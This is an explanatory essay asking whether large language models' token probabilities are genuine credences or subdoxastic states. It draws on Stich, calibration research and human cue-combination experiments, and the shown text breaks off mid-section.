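# Subdoxastic States and Whether Language Models Use Their Own Probabilities in Reasoning

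## Beliefs, subdoxastic states and token probabilities

A subdoxastic state is a psychological state that carries information and helps to cause beliefs but is not itself a belief. The philosopher Stephen Stich coined the term, and *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (Stich, 1978) applies it to stages of perception and language processing that help to produce people's beliefs, but that people cannot report or reason from in the ordinary way.

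A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Researchers often treat these probabilities as evidence of how confident the model is. Keeling and Street (2024) argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that scientists who describe how confident a model is generally mean literally that it has degrees of belief. The probabilities work much as a person's degrees of belief do if the model draws on them when it weighs evidence or chooses between risky options. But they can carry good information even if the model uses them only to select the next word, in which case they look more like the hidden stages of vision.

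### Belief and credence

To believe something, in the philosopher's sense, is to take it to be true. The attitude need not be conscious, and at any given moment a person isn't thinking about most of what they believe, such as that the mug is on the desk or that this is the twenty-first century. It is harder to say what makes a stored piece of information a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes one influential account, on which a person believes a proposition when a mental representation of it is available for any relevant inference and for deliberation about how to get what the person wants. Dispositionalists focus less on what is stored in the head and more on what the person is inclined to do, such as agreeing when someone asks, showing surprise when the proposition turns out false, and relying on it in plans. The two camps disagree about what a belief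 consists of, but both tie it to a wide range of uses.

Belief in this sense is all or nothing, but confidence comes in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief, usually given as a number between 0 (certainty that the proposition is false) and 1 (certainty that it is true). In *The Cognitive Science of Credence*, Jackson puts her credence that she will go to the gym later today at about 0.8, and that the sun will rise tomorrow at about 0.9999. An old way to measure credences is to offer bets. Someone who would pay up to 80 cents for a ticket that pays one dollar if it rains, and nothing otherwise, has a credence of 0.8 in rain. Frank Ramsey, who helped found this tradition in the 1920s, loosely described degree of belief as "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it".

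Few philosophers now think that credences are just betting dispositions. Jackson recounts Eriksson and Hájek's counterexample of a Zen monk who is quite sure which mountain he is looking at but has no preferences, and so would not bet on it. Keeling and Street similarly distinguish a behaviourist reading, on which a credence is a formal construct that a theorist derives from choices, from a mentalist one, on which it is a real internal state that helps cause those choices. They argue that scientists who attribute credences to language models need the mentalist reading, because a construct with no causal powers could give no insight into how a model works.

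Philosophers also dispute how credence relates to plain belief. Some reduce belief to high credence, some reduce credence to beliefs about probabilities, and others treat the two as separate attitudes. A lottery shows why the question is hard. Someone with one ticket in a huge fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that she will lose and still regard the matter as open. This dispute matters less here than how credences function.

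Take someone who thinks it three times as likely that a restaurant is open as that it is closed, so that her credence is 0.75. She walks past and sees dark windows. Suppose that one open restaurant in ten has dark windows at this hour, and nine closed ones in ten. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, gives her new credence:

$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.1}{0.75 \times 0.1 + 0.25 \times 0.9} = 0.25$$

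She used her old credence in that calculation, and the new one now affects what she does. A ticket paying one dollar if the restaurant is open was worth 75 cents to her and is now worth 25. Based on the same estimate, she may book a table elsewhere as a hedge, and she will tell a friend who asks that the place is probably shut.

### Subdoxastic states

"Doxastic" means belief-like, and *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, an introductory chapter on Bayesian epistemology, applies the word to belief, disbelief, certainty and credence. Subdoxastic states lie below the level of belief. Depth perception is an easy example. A person's two eyes receive slightly different images, and the visual system measures the offset between them, called binocular disparity, to work out which objects are nearer. The person then believes, for instance, that a cup is in front of a lamp. She doesn't know what the disparity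 was, and if asked why she believes the cup is in front, she can only say that it looks closer.

Stich held that subdoxastic states differ from beliefs in two ways. People can normally become aware of their beliefs and report them, and beliefs are "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief, given suitable others, can help lead to almost any conclusion. An optician who reads the disparity off an instrument forms a belief that she can use to diagnose a patient or question the instrument's accuracy. The state in the visual system carries the same information but leads only to a narrow range of beliefs, mostly about depth.

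The visual states that register binocular disparity do so in fine degrees, yet they are not credences. So a state is not a credence just because it carries a graded quantity, even a very accurate one.

### How a language model produces a token probability

Language models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. The model first converts each token of the input into a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the process in terms of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads and updates. A layer has two parts. Its attention heads gather information from the current and earlier positions, and its feed-forward network processes the result at each position separately.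 Each part adds its output to the stream, so that after layer $\ell$ the vector is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{feedforward}_\ell$$

Because each update is added to the stream, information from an early layer can remain available to later ones. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the stream as a shared communication channel among the model's components.

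After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a table of numbers called the unembedding matrix, which yields one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and a higher one means that the token is more likely to come next. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \ldots$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{z_i/T}}$$

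The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. The temperature, $T$, is typically 1 in training, but whoever runs the model can change it. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials at $T = 1$ would be about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. These sum to 11.11, so the probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At $T = 2$ the probabilities flatten to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, and at $T = 0.5$ the top token's probability rises to 0.87, but the order of the tokens stays the same at every temperature.

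The program running the model then picks a token at random, weighted by these probabilities. This step is called sampling, and common variants choose only among the few most probable tokens. The program appends the chosen token to the input and runs the model again. In Keeling and Street's example, a model asked who directed *Fight Club* may produce "David" first and "Fincher" next. The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities at each step, so if "David" had probability 0.8 and "Fincher" after it had 0.95, the full name would have probability 0.76.

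A token probability is therefore primarily an estimate about text, whereas a credence attaches to a proposition, and it is hard to derive one from the other. The obvious method is to ask the model whether Fincher directed *Fight Club* and take the probability of "Yes" as its credence. Keeling and Street object that "yes", "sure" and "absolutely" would affirm the same thing. One could add up the probabilities of all the affirmative tokens, but the model also gives some probability to irrelevant words like "triangle", so the totals for yes and no fall short of 1. Dividing by the combined total would correct for this, so if the affirmative tokens have 0.6 and the negative ones 0.2, the credence is 0.75. But part of the missing 0.2 may belong to "probably" or "unsure", which also express an attitude to the question. Rewording the question can also change all the figures.

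These are serious objections to inferring a model's credences directly from its output. They do not show that models lack credences, and Keeling and Street consider it plausible but unproven that models have them.

### Calibration

Most research on model confidence asks whether the numbers are right. A set of probabilities is calibrated when they match how often things turn out true. In the example that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give, a system makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, and 80 of them should be correct. Formally, for every value $p$ between 0 and 1,

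$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

Calibration does not require knowledge of the particular case. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier that always outputs the overall frequency of the event. In a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, a forecaster who announces a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts do not help anyone tell which days they will need an umbrella.

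The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers there, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total. Suppose a model answers 100 two-option questions. On 60 of them it gives its answer a probability of 0.9 and gets 45 right, which is 75 per cent. On the other 40 it gives 0.6 and gets 22 right, or 55 per cent. The model is overconfident in both bins, by 0.15 and 0.05, so the ECE is $0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.11$.

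Temperature scaling is a simple way to reduce this error. After training, researchers choose the value of $T$ in the softmax formula that best fits a set of questions with known answers. In the example, $T = 2$ turns 0.9 into 0.75 and 0.6 into about 0.55, and the error nearly disappears. The same options still get the highest probability, so the model still gets 67 questions right. Guo and colleagues found the method surprisingly effective on the image and document classifiers of the time. It cut the ECE of one deep image classifier from 16.5 per cent to 1.3 per cent, but on a collection of news articles it only roughly halved the error, from 8.0 to 4.1 per cent.

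Temperature scaling also works for language models. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports a best temperature of 3.3 for Google's Gemma 3 12B on 40,000 two-option questions about latitude, which lowers a raw probability of 0.99 to about 0.80. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026), a single fitted temperature consistently improved estimates of models' confidence in the meaning of their answers, as opposed to the exact wording. However, *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that a temperature fitted to one dataset transfers poorly to others.

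Training itself gives some reason to expect calibration. It penalises a model according to how little probability the model gave to the token that came next, and Guo and colleagues note the standard result that, on average, only the true conditional probabilities minimise this penalty. Their measurements also show that real networks can miss this target. But the target is the probability of each token coming next in the training text. Where many writers repeat the same mistake, a model may predict the text very well by giving the false continuation a high probability, which would make that probability a poor guide to the facts.

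### Calibration and use

Temperature scaling also shows how little we can learn about a model's inner workings from its calibration. In the example above, fitting one number outside the network reduced the calibration error from 0.11 to almost nothing without changing the network's weights. Any use the model made of its own uncertainty was therefore unchanged.

Evidence about use has to come from elsewhere. One source is a model's internal activations, the numbers that its layers compute while processing a text. A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read some quantity, such as whether a statement is true, from these activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. In an intervention, researchers change the activations and observe how the output changes, to test what the output depends on. Another source is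 the chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer, often because the user has asked it to reason step by step. Readers can look through this text for places where uncertainty enters the reasoning.

A system's probabilities are calibrated if they match how often events occur, and integrated if the rest of the system uses them. Either can be present without the other. A pump controller might log an accurate probability of failure every minute but run the pump the same way whatever the figure. A reckless gambler is badly calibrated, but he clearly has credences, because his inflated confidence shapes his bets, his plans and his advice to friends. Among language models, the link between apparent belief and action seems to vary. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers each model's beliefs from many of its responses and finds them much less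 coherently related to action in weak models than in capable ones. Those inferred beliefs are not token probabilities, however. Even perfectly calibrated token probabilities could serve only to choose the next word, so calibration alone doesn't show that they are credences. We also need to know whether the model uses them when it weighs evidence, takes a risk or hedges a claim.

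## What it takes for a state to be inferentially integrated

A credence has many uses, but it is not obvious how many of them a state must have to count as a credence. Stich approached the same problem for belief by asking why people readily call some states beliefs but not others that carry the same information. He distinguished beliefs by two features, access to consciousness and inferential promiscuity (which he also called integration).

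### The two marks of belief

Access covers several abilities. A cooperative adult who believes something will agree when asked whether it is so, and she can also say whether she believes it. Toddlers can often do the first but not the second. Even a person who is paralysed or wants to mislead will usually be aware of the answer when she hears the question. Stich allows for the unconscious beliefs that psychoanalysts describe by supposing that some mechanism blocks their usual route to awareness. He knows of no such mechanism for grammar. Speakers are not aware of the rules of their language, and he remarks that writing a grammar would be much easier if they were.

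An experiment by the psychologist Eckhard Hess shows why access alone does not distinguish beliefs from subdoxastic states. He showed men two nearly identical photographs of a girl, one retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men regularly found her more attractive in the retouched photograph but could not say why, and most could not point to any difference. Some process in them had evidently registered the size of her pupils. Yet at least some of the men might have noticed the pupils if Hess had asked about them, just as people who are thinking of something else can give their mother's maiden name when asked. If access were the only mark of belief, the state that registered pupil size would look much like an ordinary belief.

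Stich admits that the intuition is weaker here than in his other cases, but he still thinks the state is not a belief. The question about the maiden name brings to mind something the woman already believed, whereas a question about the pupils starts a process that forms a new belief. Stich needs the second mark to justify treating the two differently. Suppose one of the men also believes that the girl's earlobes are larger in the retouched photograph. If he believed the same of her pupils, he could conclude that several of her features were enlarged. The state that registers pupil size does not lead him to that conclusion unless it first produces a conscious belief about the pupils.

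The philosopher Martin Davies, who developed the distinction in the 1980s, had further reasons not to base it on access. According to Skidelsky's *La distinción doxástico-subdoxástico* (2007), he argued that people may have unconscious beliefs, that they reason by rules they cannot state, and that a subdoxastic state might surface in experience, say as a twinge, without becoming a belief. Skidelsky finds these arguments mostly weak but agrees that access does not separate beliefs from subdoxastic states. Integration is also a more practical criterion for studying language models, because researchers can test for it without first deciding whether a model is conscious.

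### Isolation in both directions

If someone believes that *p*, and comes to believe that if *p* then *q*, she may well conclude that *q*. In principle she could acquire a conditional linking almost any two propositions, which is why beliefs are so inferentially promiscuous. Stich claims that a belief can lead to many others through inference. He does not claim that people draw every inference that logic permits, or only valid ones.

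Stich's best-known example uses a grammatical rule, *r*. Assume that every competent speaker's language system stores *r* and applies it whenever she hears a sentence. (Stich suspects that speakers do not store rules in this form, but the assumption keeps the comparison simple.) Suppose that one speaker has read some linguistics and believes that if *r* holds, then Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. Both premises are stored in her head, but she does not conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, and if asked, she would say she didn't know. A linguist who shares her conditional belief and also believes *r*, even wrongly, is likely to draw the conclusion at once. The linguist can also use *r* as evidence against a theory. If she had thought that no rule of grammar has a certain feature, and *r* has it, she can give up that generalisation. Merely storing *r*, as every speaker does, would not have let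 her do this.

Isolation limits what can lead to a state as well as what the state can lead to, and binocular disparity illustrates the first limit more clearly than that example does. When a person views one of the random-dot patterns that Béla Julesz used to study depth perception, a state in her visual system might represent that a dot on the left retina lies slightly further toward the nose than its counterpart on the right. She could come to believe the same thing by hearing it from someone she trusts, reading it off an instrument, or inferring it from an unrelated fact together with a suitable conditional. None of this would put her visual system into the corresponding state, and Stich thinks it likely that no belief can lead to that state by inference.

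He allows subdoxastic states some contact with beliefs. Stored grammatical information helps to produce beliefs about what someone has said and about which sentences are grammatical, just as information about binocular disparity helps to produce beliefs about depth. But these routes to belief are few and specialised.

### Whether only beliefs can enter into inferences

Stich grants here that states deep in the visual system may take part in inference. Gilbert Harman had drawn a more radical conclusion from the same idea in *Thought* (1973). People judge how far away an object is from cues such as overlapping surfaces and changes in texture, and these cues make the judgement reasonable. Harman thought it natural to call this inference, much as people say that a computer infers. He traced the process back to the stimulation of the retina, because even the way things look already depends on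 it. Since the perceiver uses these stimulations as one uses beliefs in inference, Harman saw some reason to say that the perceiver believes them. If he is right, almost no states are subdoxastic.

Stich accepted much of this. He found it plausible that early perception resembles ordinary reasoning closely enough to count as inference. He thought that only research could establish the resemblance, and that what sounds natural was irrelevant. But he rejected the principle that only beliefs can enter into inferences. If early vision involves inference, then states that are not beliefs can enter into inferences too.

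This disagreement is about more than words. Anyone who adopted Harman's usage would still need a new name for the states that people ordinarily call beliefs, because those states would still differ from the others in access and integration. Harman ran into the difference when he tried to say what the perceiver believes. Most people know nothing about their retinal nerves, so it would be odd to credit them with beliefs about how light is stimulating those nerves. He answered that the content of the stimulations might be impossible to put into words. Stich thought that we can say what a disparity state represents, and that the trouble comes only from insisting that the person believes it.

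The dispute bears on language models. Engineers call running a trained model "inference", and every number the model computes while producing a token can contribute to the result. If that were inference in Harman's sense, his principle would turn all of those numbers into beliefs, including token probabilities, and there would be nothing left to investigate. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager 2026) gives a reason not to count this computation as the model's own inference. It points out that seeing requires inference, but the early visual system makes that inference and the person does not. Similarly, a model could have an ability that depends on inference inside it without making inferences itself.

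### Many projects, and concepts that recombine

Gareth Evans wrote about tacit knowledge of grammar in the early 1980s. As Skidelsky reports his view, a belief can serve many different projects because it can combine with different desires to give reasons for different actions. Someone who believes that the tap water is contaminated may boil it before drinking, warn a neighbour, or fill a bottle as evidence for a lawsuit against the water company. A stored rule of grammar, by contrast, only helps a speaker understand and judge sentences, whatever she wants.

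Davies tried to explain this breadth using Evans's generality constraint, which says roughly that a thinker must be able to recombine the parts of her thoughts. If she can think that the cup is chipped, and has the concept of being heavy, she must also be able to think that the cup is heavy. A disparity state need not meet this condition. The visual system can represent that a dot is displaced, but it may have no way to represent that the dot is expensive or that a teacup is displaced. Davies concluded that subdoxastic states have content that is not conceptualised, meaning that a person can be in such a state without having the concepts we would use to describe it. He thought this difference underlies both marks that Stich had identified.

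Skidelsky argues that none of these criteria draws a principled line. She cites perceptual experience as a counterexample to Davies's criterion. People can tell apart shades of red for which they have no concepts, so many philosophers, including Davies, hold that experience has non-conceptual content. But a conscious experience of red is very different from an early stage of visual processing, so non-conceptual content cannot be what makes a state subdoxastic.

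She argues against integration using examples from the philosopher Mark Richard. Someone may believe that if Twain is asleep there will be trouble, and also believe that Clemens is asleep, yet not conclude that there will be trouble, because they don't connect the two names. Both premises are beliefs, so the failure to combine them does not show that either is subdoxastic. Richard also imagined a person who came to believe that Finland had invaded Canada whenever they heard a sentence with a certain grammatical structure. This person would move from a subdoxastic state to a belief about an unrelated subject, much as if they had reasoned from the conditional "if someone utters a sentence with this structure, Finland has invaded Canada".

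The examples are strong evidence against a sharp boundary but much weaker evidence against a difference of degree. In the Finland case, one peculiar link does not make a state promiscuous. Suppose the person could use any conditional of that kind as soon as she heard it, and the stored structure led her to the right conclusion each time. The structure would then be integrated by Stich's standard, and it would no longer seem strange to say that she believed the sentence had that structure.

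Skidelsky prefers to ask whether a state belongs to the whole person or only to one of the person's subsystems. This is hard to apply to a language model because it is unclear what corresponds to the person. Gottlieb and colleagues note that it might be the underlying model or any one of the many instances running at a given time.

### Isolation and encapsulation

Writers on this subject sometimes call subdoxastic states "informationally encapsulated", which is Jerry Fodor's term. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Fodor argued that perception and language processing rely on specialised systems, or modules, that cannot draw on most of what the person believes. Encapsulation limits the information that can get into a process, whereas isolation limits both what can lead to a state and what that state can lead to.

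Limits on what information can affect a state often go together with limits on what the state can affect, as they do in stereoscopic vision, but either can occur without the other. An encapsulated process can have a widely available result. The belief that the cup is in front of the lamp comes from a process that ignores most of what the person knows, yet she can use that belief for any purpose. Conversely, a state that registers how embarrassing a situation is might be affected by almost any belief, such as the belief that the microphone was on, but have no effect except to make a person blush. According to Skidelsky, Davies too denied that modularity explains why subdoxastic states are isolated.

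Token probabilities may resemble the blushing state. Anything in the preceding text can influence them, including instructions, arguments and facts on any subject, so they do not seem encapsulated as disparity is. But it is unclear what they affect in turn, and they may affect only the choice of the next token.

### Compartmentalised beliefs

Human beliefs are less integrated than the picture of belief as a single network implies. Egan's *Fragmented Models of Belief* collects cases in which people have a piece of information for some purposes but not for others. For example, Lucille hesitates and says she doesn't know when someone asks her to name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, but says "Yes, of course" when asked whether the name was Gretl. No single credence explains both answers, because the confident yes fits a high credence in "Gretl", while the hesitation suggests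 that she spreads her credence over many names.

A friend of Egan's was watching a film when a storm cut the power, so the friend went upstairs to check email on the computer instead. The friend clearly knew that computers need electricity, but did not use that knowledge in deciding what to do. The philosopher David Lewis reported that he had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. As Egan fills in the story, Lewis would have pointed one way for north when walking along the street and another way when sitting on the train.

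In *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, Marley-Payne asks whether there is a four-letter English word that ends in E-N-Y. Many people cannot think of one, though they could easily spell "deny" if asked. If a state had to be integrated with *all* of a person's other beliefs to count as a belief, hardly anything would count. Marley-Payne finds it more plausible that a belief must be integrated with enough others.

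But Marley-Payne argues that many states people cannot put into words meet this weaker condition. In a rally in the 2006 Wimbledon final, Roger Federer hit three backhands down the line to keep Rafael Nadal on one side of the court. He then hit two hard shots to the other side, and when Nadal's reply fell short, Federer won the point with a sharply angled return. The plan depended on his knowledge of Nadal's speed and his own strokes as well as the ball's position, and it unfolded too fast for conscious deliberation. Marley-Payne accepts what Stich says about grammar but denies that every state we cannot consciously access is so limited.

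This gives us a reason to doubt that the two marks, integration and access, go together. Stich suspected that they do for some underlying reason, but he could not say what it was. If Marley-Payne is right, a state can be fairly well integrated even though its owner cannot report it. A language model might then make good use of its own confidence even if it describes that confidence badly.

Compartmentalised beliefs differ from subdoxastic states in how little prompting people need to start using them in reasoning. Lucille needs only to hear the name, and Egan's friend would have answered correctly if anyone had asked whether the computer would work in a power cut. No hint or reminder short of a course in linguistics gets an ordinary speaker to reason from rule *r*. Stich says only that subdoxastic states are "largely" isolated. It therefore makes sense to treat integration as a matter of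 degree, with ordinary beliefs towards one end and disparity states close to the other. A model that doesn't use its uncertainty under one wording of a question might still use it under another, so a single failure is weak evidence of isolation.

### A use condition for language models

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for a representation inside a language model to count as a belief. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy means, roughly, that the representation tracks the truth on matters where we would expect the model to know it. Coherence rules out, for example, marking both a claim and its negation as true. Uniformity means that the representation takes the same form across subjects, so that truth in geography and truth in arithmetic do not need separate codes. Lastly,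 the model has to use the representation.

On one proposal, the state is an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false, or gives it some level of confidence. The model must use the tag, along with other information it has computed, to work out what to output. Researchers look for the tag inside the model because the standard ways of measuring human credences don't work on language models. Nobody can actually pay a model for a winning bet, and it is unclear whether it would care about the money.

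Some sceptics object that a language model can't have beliefs because all it does is predict sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's task with how it performs that task. Humans are partly the product of a process that maximises reproductive fitness, yet they track the truth in some domains. A model might also learn to track the truth because doing so helps it predict text. This answers the objection in principle, but it gives no evidence that any particular model tracks the truth.

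The use condition is a rather permissive test of integration. A tag that only helped pick answers in a quiz would satisfy it to some extent. On a loose reading, so would a token probability, which by nature affects the output. To distinguish a credence from an informative but isolated number, we also need to know how widely the model uses the number and whether its size makes a difference.

### Four tests for a graded state

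Four tests follow from these arguments, although none of the philosophers above states them in this form:

1. The state serves many unrelated tasks.
2. Its degree, and not only its content, changes the outcome.
3. It combines with a premise that someone supplies on the spot.
4. Varied evidence can revise it.

These tests do not require the state to be conscious or reportable. A state can pass only some of them, and ordinary human credences would not always pass them all.

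The first test, drawn from Evans, is whether a state serves unrelated projects. The projects must be unrelated because a single specialised mechanism may serve several similar ones. A stored rule of grammar helps a speaker both to understand sentences and to judge whether they are well formed, but these tasks are similar. A person's credence about tomorrow's rain can affect whether she waters the garden, which shoes she packs and what she tells her mother on the phone. If a language model's uncertainty about a date affected only whether it gave the date or declined to answer, that would be modest evidence of integration. The evidence would be stronger if the same uncertainty also affected how the model planned a search for sources, or how much it advised a user to stake on the answer.

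Degree needs its own test because a plain belief could pass all the others. Suppose a couple planning an outdoor party can hire a tent for £300, and rain without a tent would cost them £1,000 in ruined food and furniture. On average, the tent is worth hiring if the chance of rain is above 300/1,000, or 0.3. The couple should therefore hire it if their credence in rain is 0.4, but not if it is 0.2. In both cases they think it will probably stay dry, so a plain belief in dry weather cannot explain the difference. A model that used only which answer was most probable, and not by how much, would go without the tent in both cases.

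Sampling does respond to degree, since a token with a probability of 0.4 is picked twice as often as one with 0.2. But the program that picks tokens does this in the same fixed way whatever the text is about. A model passes the test only if the degree also affects something other than the draw.

The third test is a version of the Chomsky example. Tell a linguist that a certain theory has a 90 per cent chance of being wrong if *r* holds, and only a 10 per cent chance if it does not. Her credence that the theory is wrong should then depend on her credence *c* in *r*:

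$$P(\text{theory wrong}) = 0.9\,c + 0.1\,(1 - c)$$

If *c* is 0.7 the result is 0.66, and if *c* is 0.3 the result is 0.34. A speaker whose language system merely stores *r* cannot use *r* in this kind of inference. The premise has to be new, because training could have built a direct link between two familiar ideas, like the link from a sentence structure to the invasion of Canada. The premise should also be worded in more than one way, in case the model has trouble like Richard's with Twain and Clemens.

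Finally, a credence should be open to revision by many kinds of evidence. Disparity is not, and neither is a learned disgust. Gottlieb and colleagues quote an example from the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum. Someone eats lutefisk, a Nordic dish of dried fish treated with lye, and gets sick. The person learns that the cause was poison on the fish, but the smell of lutefisk still brings on nausea. Repeated exposure without the bad effect (extinction) or pairing with something of the opposite value (counterconditioning) weakens such an association, but good reasons do not.

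Gottlieb and colleagues argue that language models, if they think at all, think only in this associative way. They say that further training on new text works like extinction and that fine-tuning on human ratings works like counterconditioning. Changing the temperature does not act on any particular step of thought. They call conversation the trickiest case, but deny that it is rational revision either. Their argument depends heavily on that last judgement, because conversation is where a user can give a model reasons. If a model became less confident after a correction from a reliable source but not from an unreliable one, and adjusted similarly to a calculation or an instrument reading, mere association would be a less natural explanation.

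A state that works as a credence should respond to what the evidence supports, roughly in proportion to its strength, whether the evidence is testimony, a measurement or an argument. A probability that merely changes with the prompt does not meet this standard. For example, writing "Sydney" several times in a prompt may raise the probability that the model produces the word again, but the repetition is not evidence that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

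## Experiments on human vision and grammar

Stich took his main examples of subdoxastic states from vision and grammar. Psychologists can measure quite precisely how strongly a visual signal affects what people see, then check whether the signal affects anything else.

### Depth from random dots

To perceive depth with two eyes, the visual system has to find the matching points in the two views itself. Béla Julesz of Bell Laboratories complained in *Binocular Depth Perception of Computer-Generated Patterns* (1960) that comparing this process to a range finder made it look trivial. A range finder measures distance by trigonometry after its operator chooses a part of the object and lines it up in both views.

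Julesz designed patterns in which the only cue to depth was the difference between the two eyes' images. *Stereoscopic depth without monocular recognition* (Wade, 2025) describes the method. A computer filled a grid of about 100 × 100 cells with black and white at random, then made a copy with one region, usually a square, shifted sideways. One eye saw the original and the other saw the copy. Neither picture alone shows a square, and since about half the cells in a row are black, any black cell has about fifty possible matches in the same row of the other picture. Yet people who viewed the two together saw a square in front of the background or behind it, depending on the direction of the shift.

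The technique predates computers. Around 1870, Santiago Ramón y Cajal, later famous for his drawings of nerve cells, hid messages in pairs of photographs covered with random marks, so that nobody could read a message from one photograph alone. Julesz was thinking of aerial reconnaissance. Wade reports that Julesz knew a camouflaged target stands out in depth when an analyst views two photographs taken from different positions.

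The visual system finds the shift by comparing small samples of the two images. *Depth Perception Not Found in Human Observers* likens this to a cross-correlation, which measures how well two patterns agree at each possible offset. The computation begins in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and is very precise. In Stich's example, the offset is five seconds of arc, or 1/720 of a degree.

In an ordinary scene, someone might judge that a cup is in front of a lamp because she notices that the cup hides part of the lamp. The random dots contain no such clues, so a viewer who sees depth in them must be using disparity. But she cannot report the size of the disparity, and she may not realise that the two pictures differ.

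### Combining cues

Outside the laboratory, disparity usually works alongside perspective, texture and other cues, and the hand may supply information as well. These sources rarely agree exactly, and some are more reliable than others. Suppose that two estimates of the same quantity, $s_1$ and $s_2$, are right on average and have independent errors with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. The most precise weighted average gives each estimate a weight proportional to the inverse of its variance:

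$$\hat{s} = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2, \qquad w_i = \frac{1/\sigma_i^2}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}$$

The variance of the combined estimate is

$$\frac{1}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}$$

Someone looking at a block while holding it might estimate its height as 55 mm by sight, with a standard deviation of 1 mm, and 60 mm by touch, with a standard deviation of 2 mm. The inverse variances are 1 and 0.25, so weighting the estimates in proportion to them gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and a combined estimate of 56 mm. The variance of the combined estimate is 0.8 mm², compared with 1 mm² for sight alone. A simple average would have a variance of 1.25 mm², so using sight alone would be more precise than weighting the two equally. If bad light raised the standard deviation of sight to 4 mm, the weights would swap and the combined estimate would be 59 mm.

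Ernst and Banks (2002), in *Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion*, tested whether people follow this rule. Observers used sight, touch or both to judge which of two ridges was taller. The visible ridge was a random-dot display, which the researchers could make less reliable by adding noise to the depth of the dots. They first measured how variable people's judgements were with each sense alone, and used this to predict how people would weigh the two senses together. They then presented ridges whose visible height differed slightly from their felt height. People's judgements were close to the predictions. They relied mostly on vision when the display was clear, and more on touch as the noise increased.

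How people combine vision and touch also depends on where the signals come from. Gepshtein, Burge and colleagues (2005) conclude that the mechanism that combines them is specialised for signals from the same place. This makes sense, because a shape felt in one place and a shape seen in another probably belong to different objects.

These results show that the nervous system responds to how reliable a signal is as well as to what it indicates, but not that it stores reliability as a separate number. A noisy image might simply produce a weaker signal, which would have less influence on the result.

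### When the separate estimates disappear

Averaging loses information, because many pairs of estimates have the same average. In *Combining sensory information*, Hillis, Ernst and colleagues (2002) asked whether people can still use the separate estimates after combining them. One task involved the slant of a surface, which people can judge from disparity and from the gradual change in texture as the surface recedes. Suppose the weights are again 0.8 for disparity and 0.2 for texture. If disparity indicates a slant of 31 degrees and texture indicates 26, the average is 30. An observer who had only the average could not tell this surface from one on which both cues indicate 30 degrees.

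The researchers showed people three stimuli at a time and asked them to pick the odd one out. When the differences in disparity and texture cancelled, observers could miss a difference they would have noticed from either cue alone. Hillis and colleagues concluded that people lose the separate estimates from each cue when both cues are visual, but keep them when one comes from vision and the other from touch. Someone holding the block can therefore notice that it feels taller than it looks. But if she learns that the texture of a slanted surface is misleading, she may have no separate impression of its disparity to use instead.

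This isolation is more severe than an inability to put something into words. The observers only had to notice that one surface differed from the other two, without describing disparity or knowing what it was. Their visual systems had the information needed to do this and had already used it to compute the average.

Scientists often describe cue combination as Bayesian inference by the brain. Ludwig and Munroe argue in *Unconscious Inference Theories of Cognitive Achievement* that such processes are not really inferences, however closely they follow Bayes' rule. People who neglect base rates still make inferences, though bad ones, and a mere association between two thoughts might happen to produce the same change in belief as Bayes' rule. On the account they adopt, someone who infers a conclusion must in some sense take the premises to support it.

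Ludwig and Munroe illustrate the problem with the Ponzo illusion, in which two equal bars lie across a drawing of a receding railway track and the upper one looks longer. The usual explanation is that the visual system works out each bar's size from its apparent distance and the angle it takes up at the eye. But the viewer just sees a longer bar and doesn't treat the distance as support for anything. Even if Ludwig and Munroe set too strict a standard for inference, a process can be nearly optimal without giving the person a premise that she can use elsewhere.

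### Rewards and penalties

Uncertainty affects what people perceive in cue combination, and experiments with rewards and penalties show that it can also affect their choices. In *Statistical Decision Theory and the Selection of Rapid, Goal-Directed Movements*, Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy (2003) asked people to touch a small circle on a screen within 700 milliseconds. A hit earned 100 points, worth money. A second circle overlapped the target or lay close to it, and the penalty for touching it was 0, 100 or 500 points, depending on the condition.

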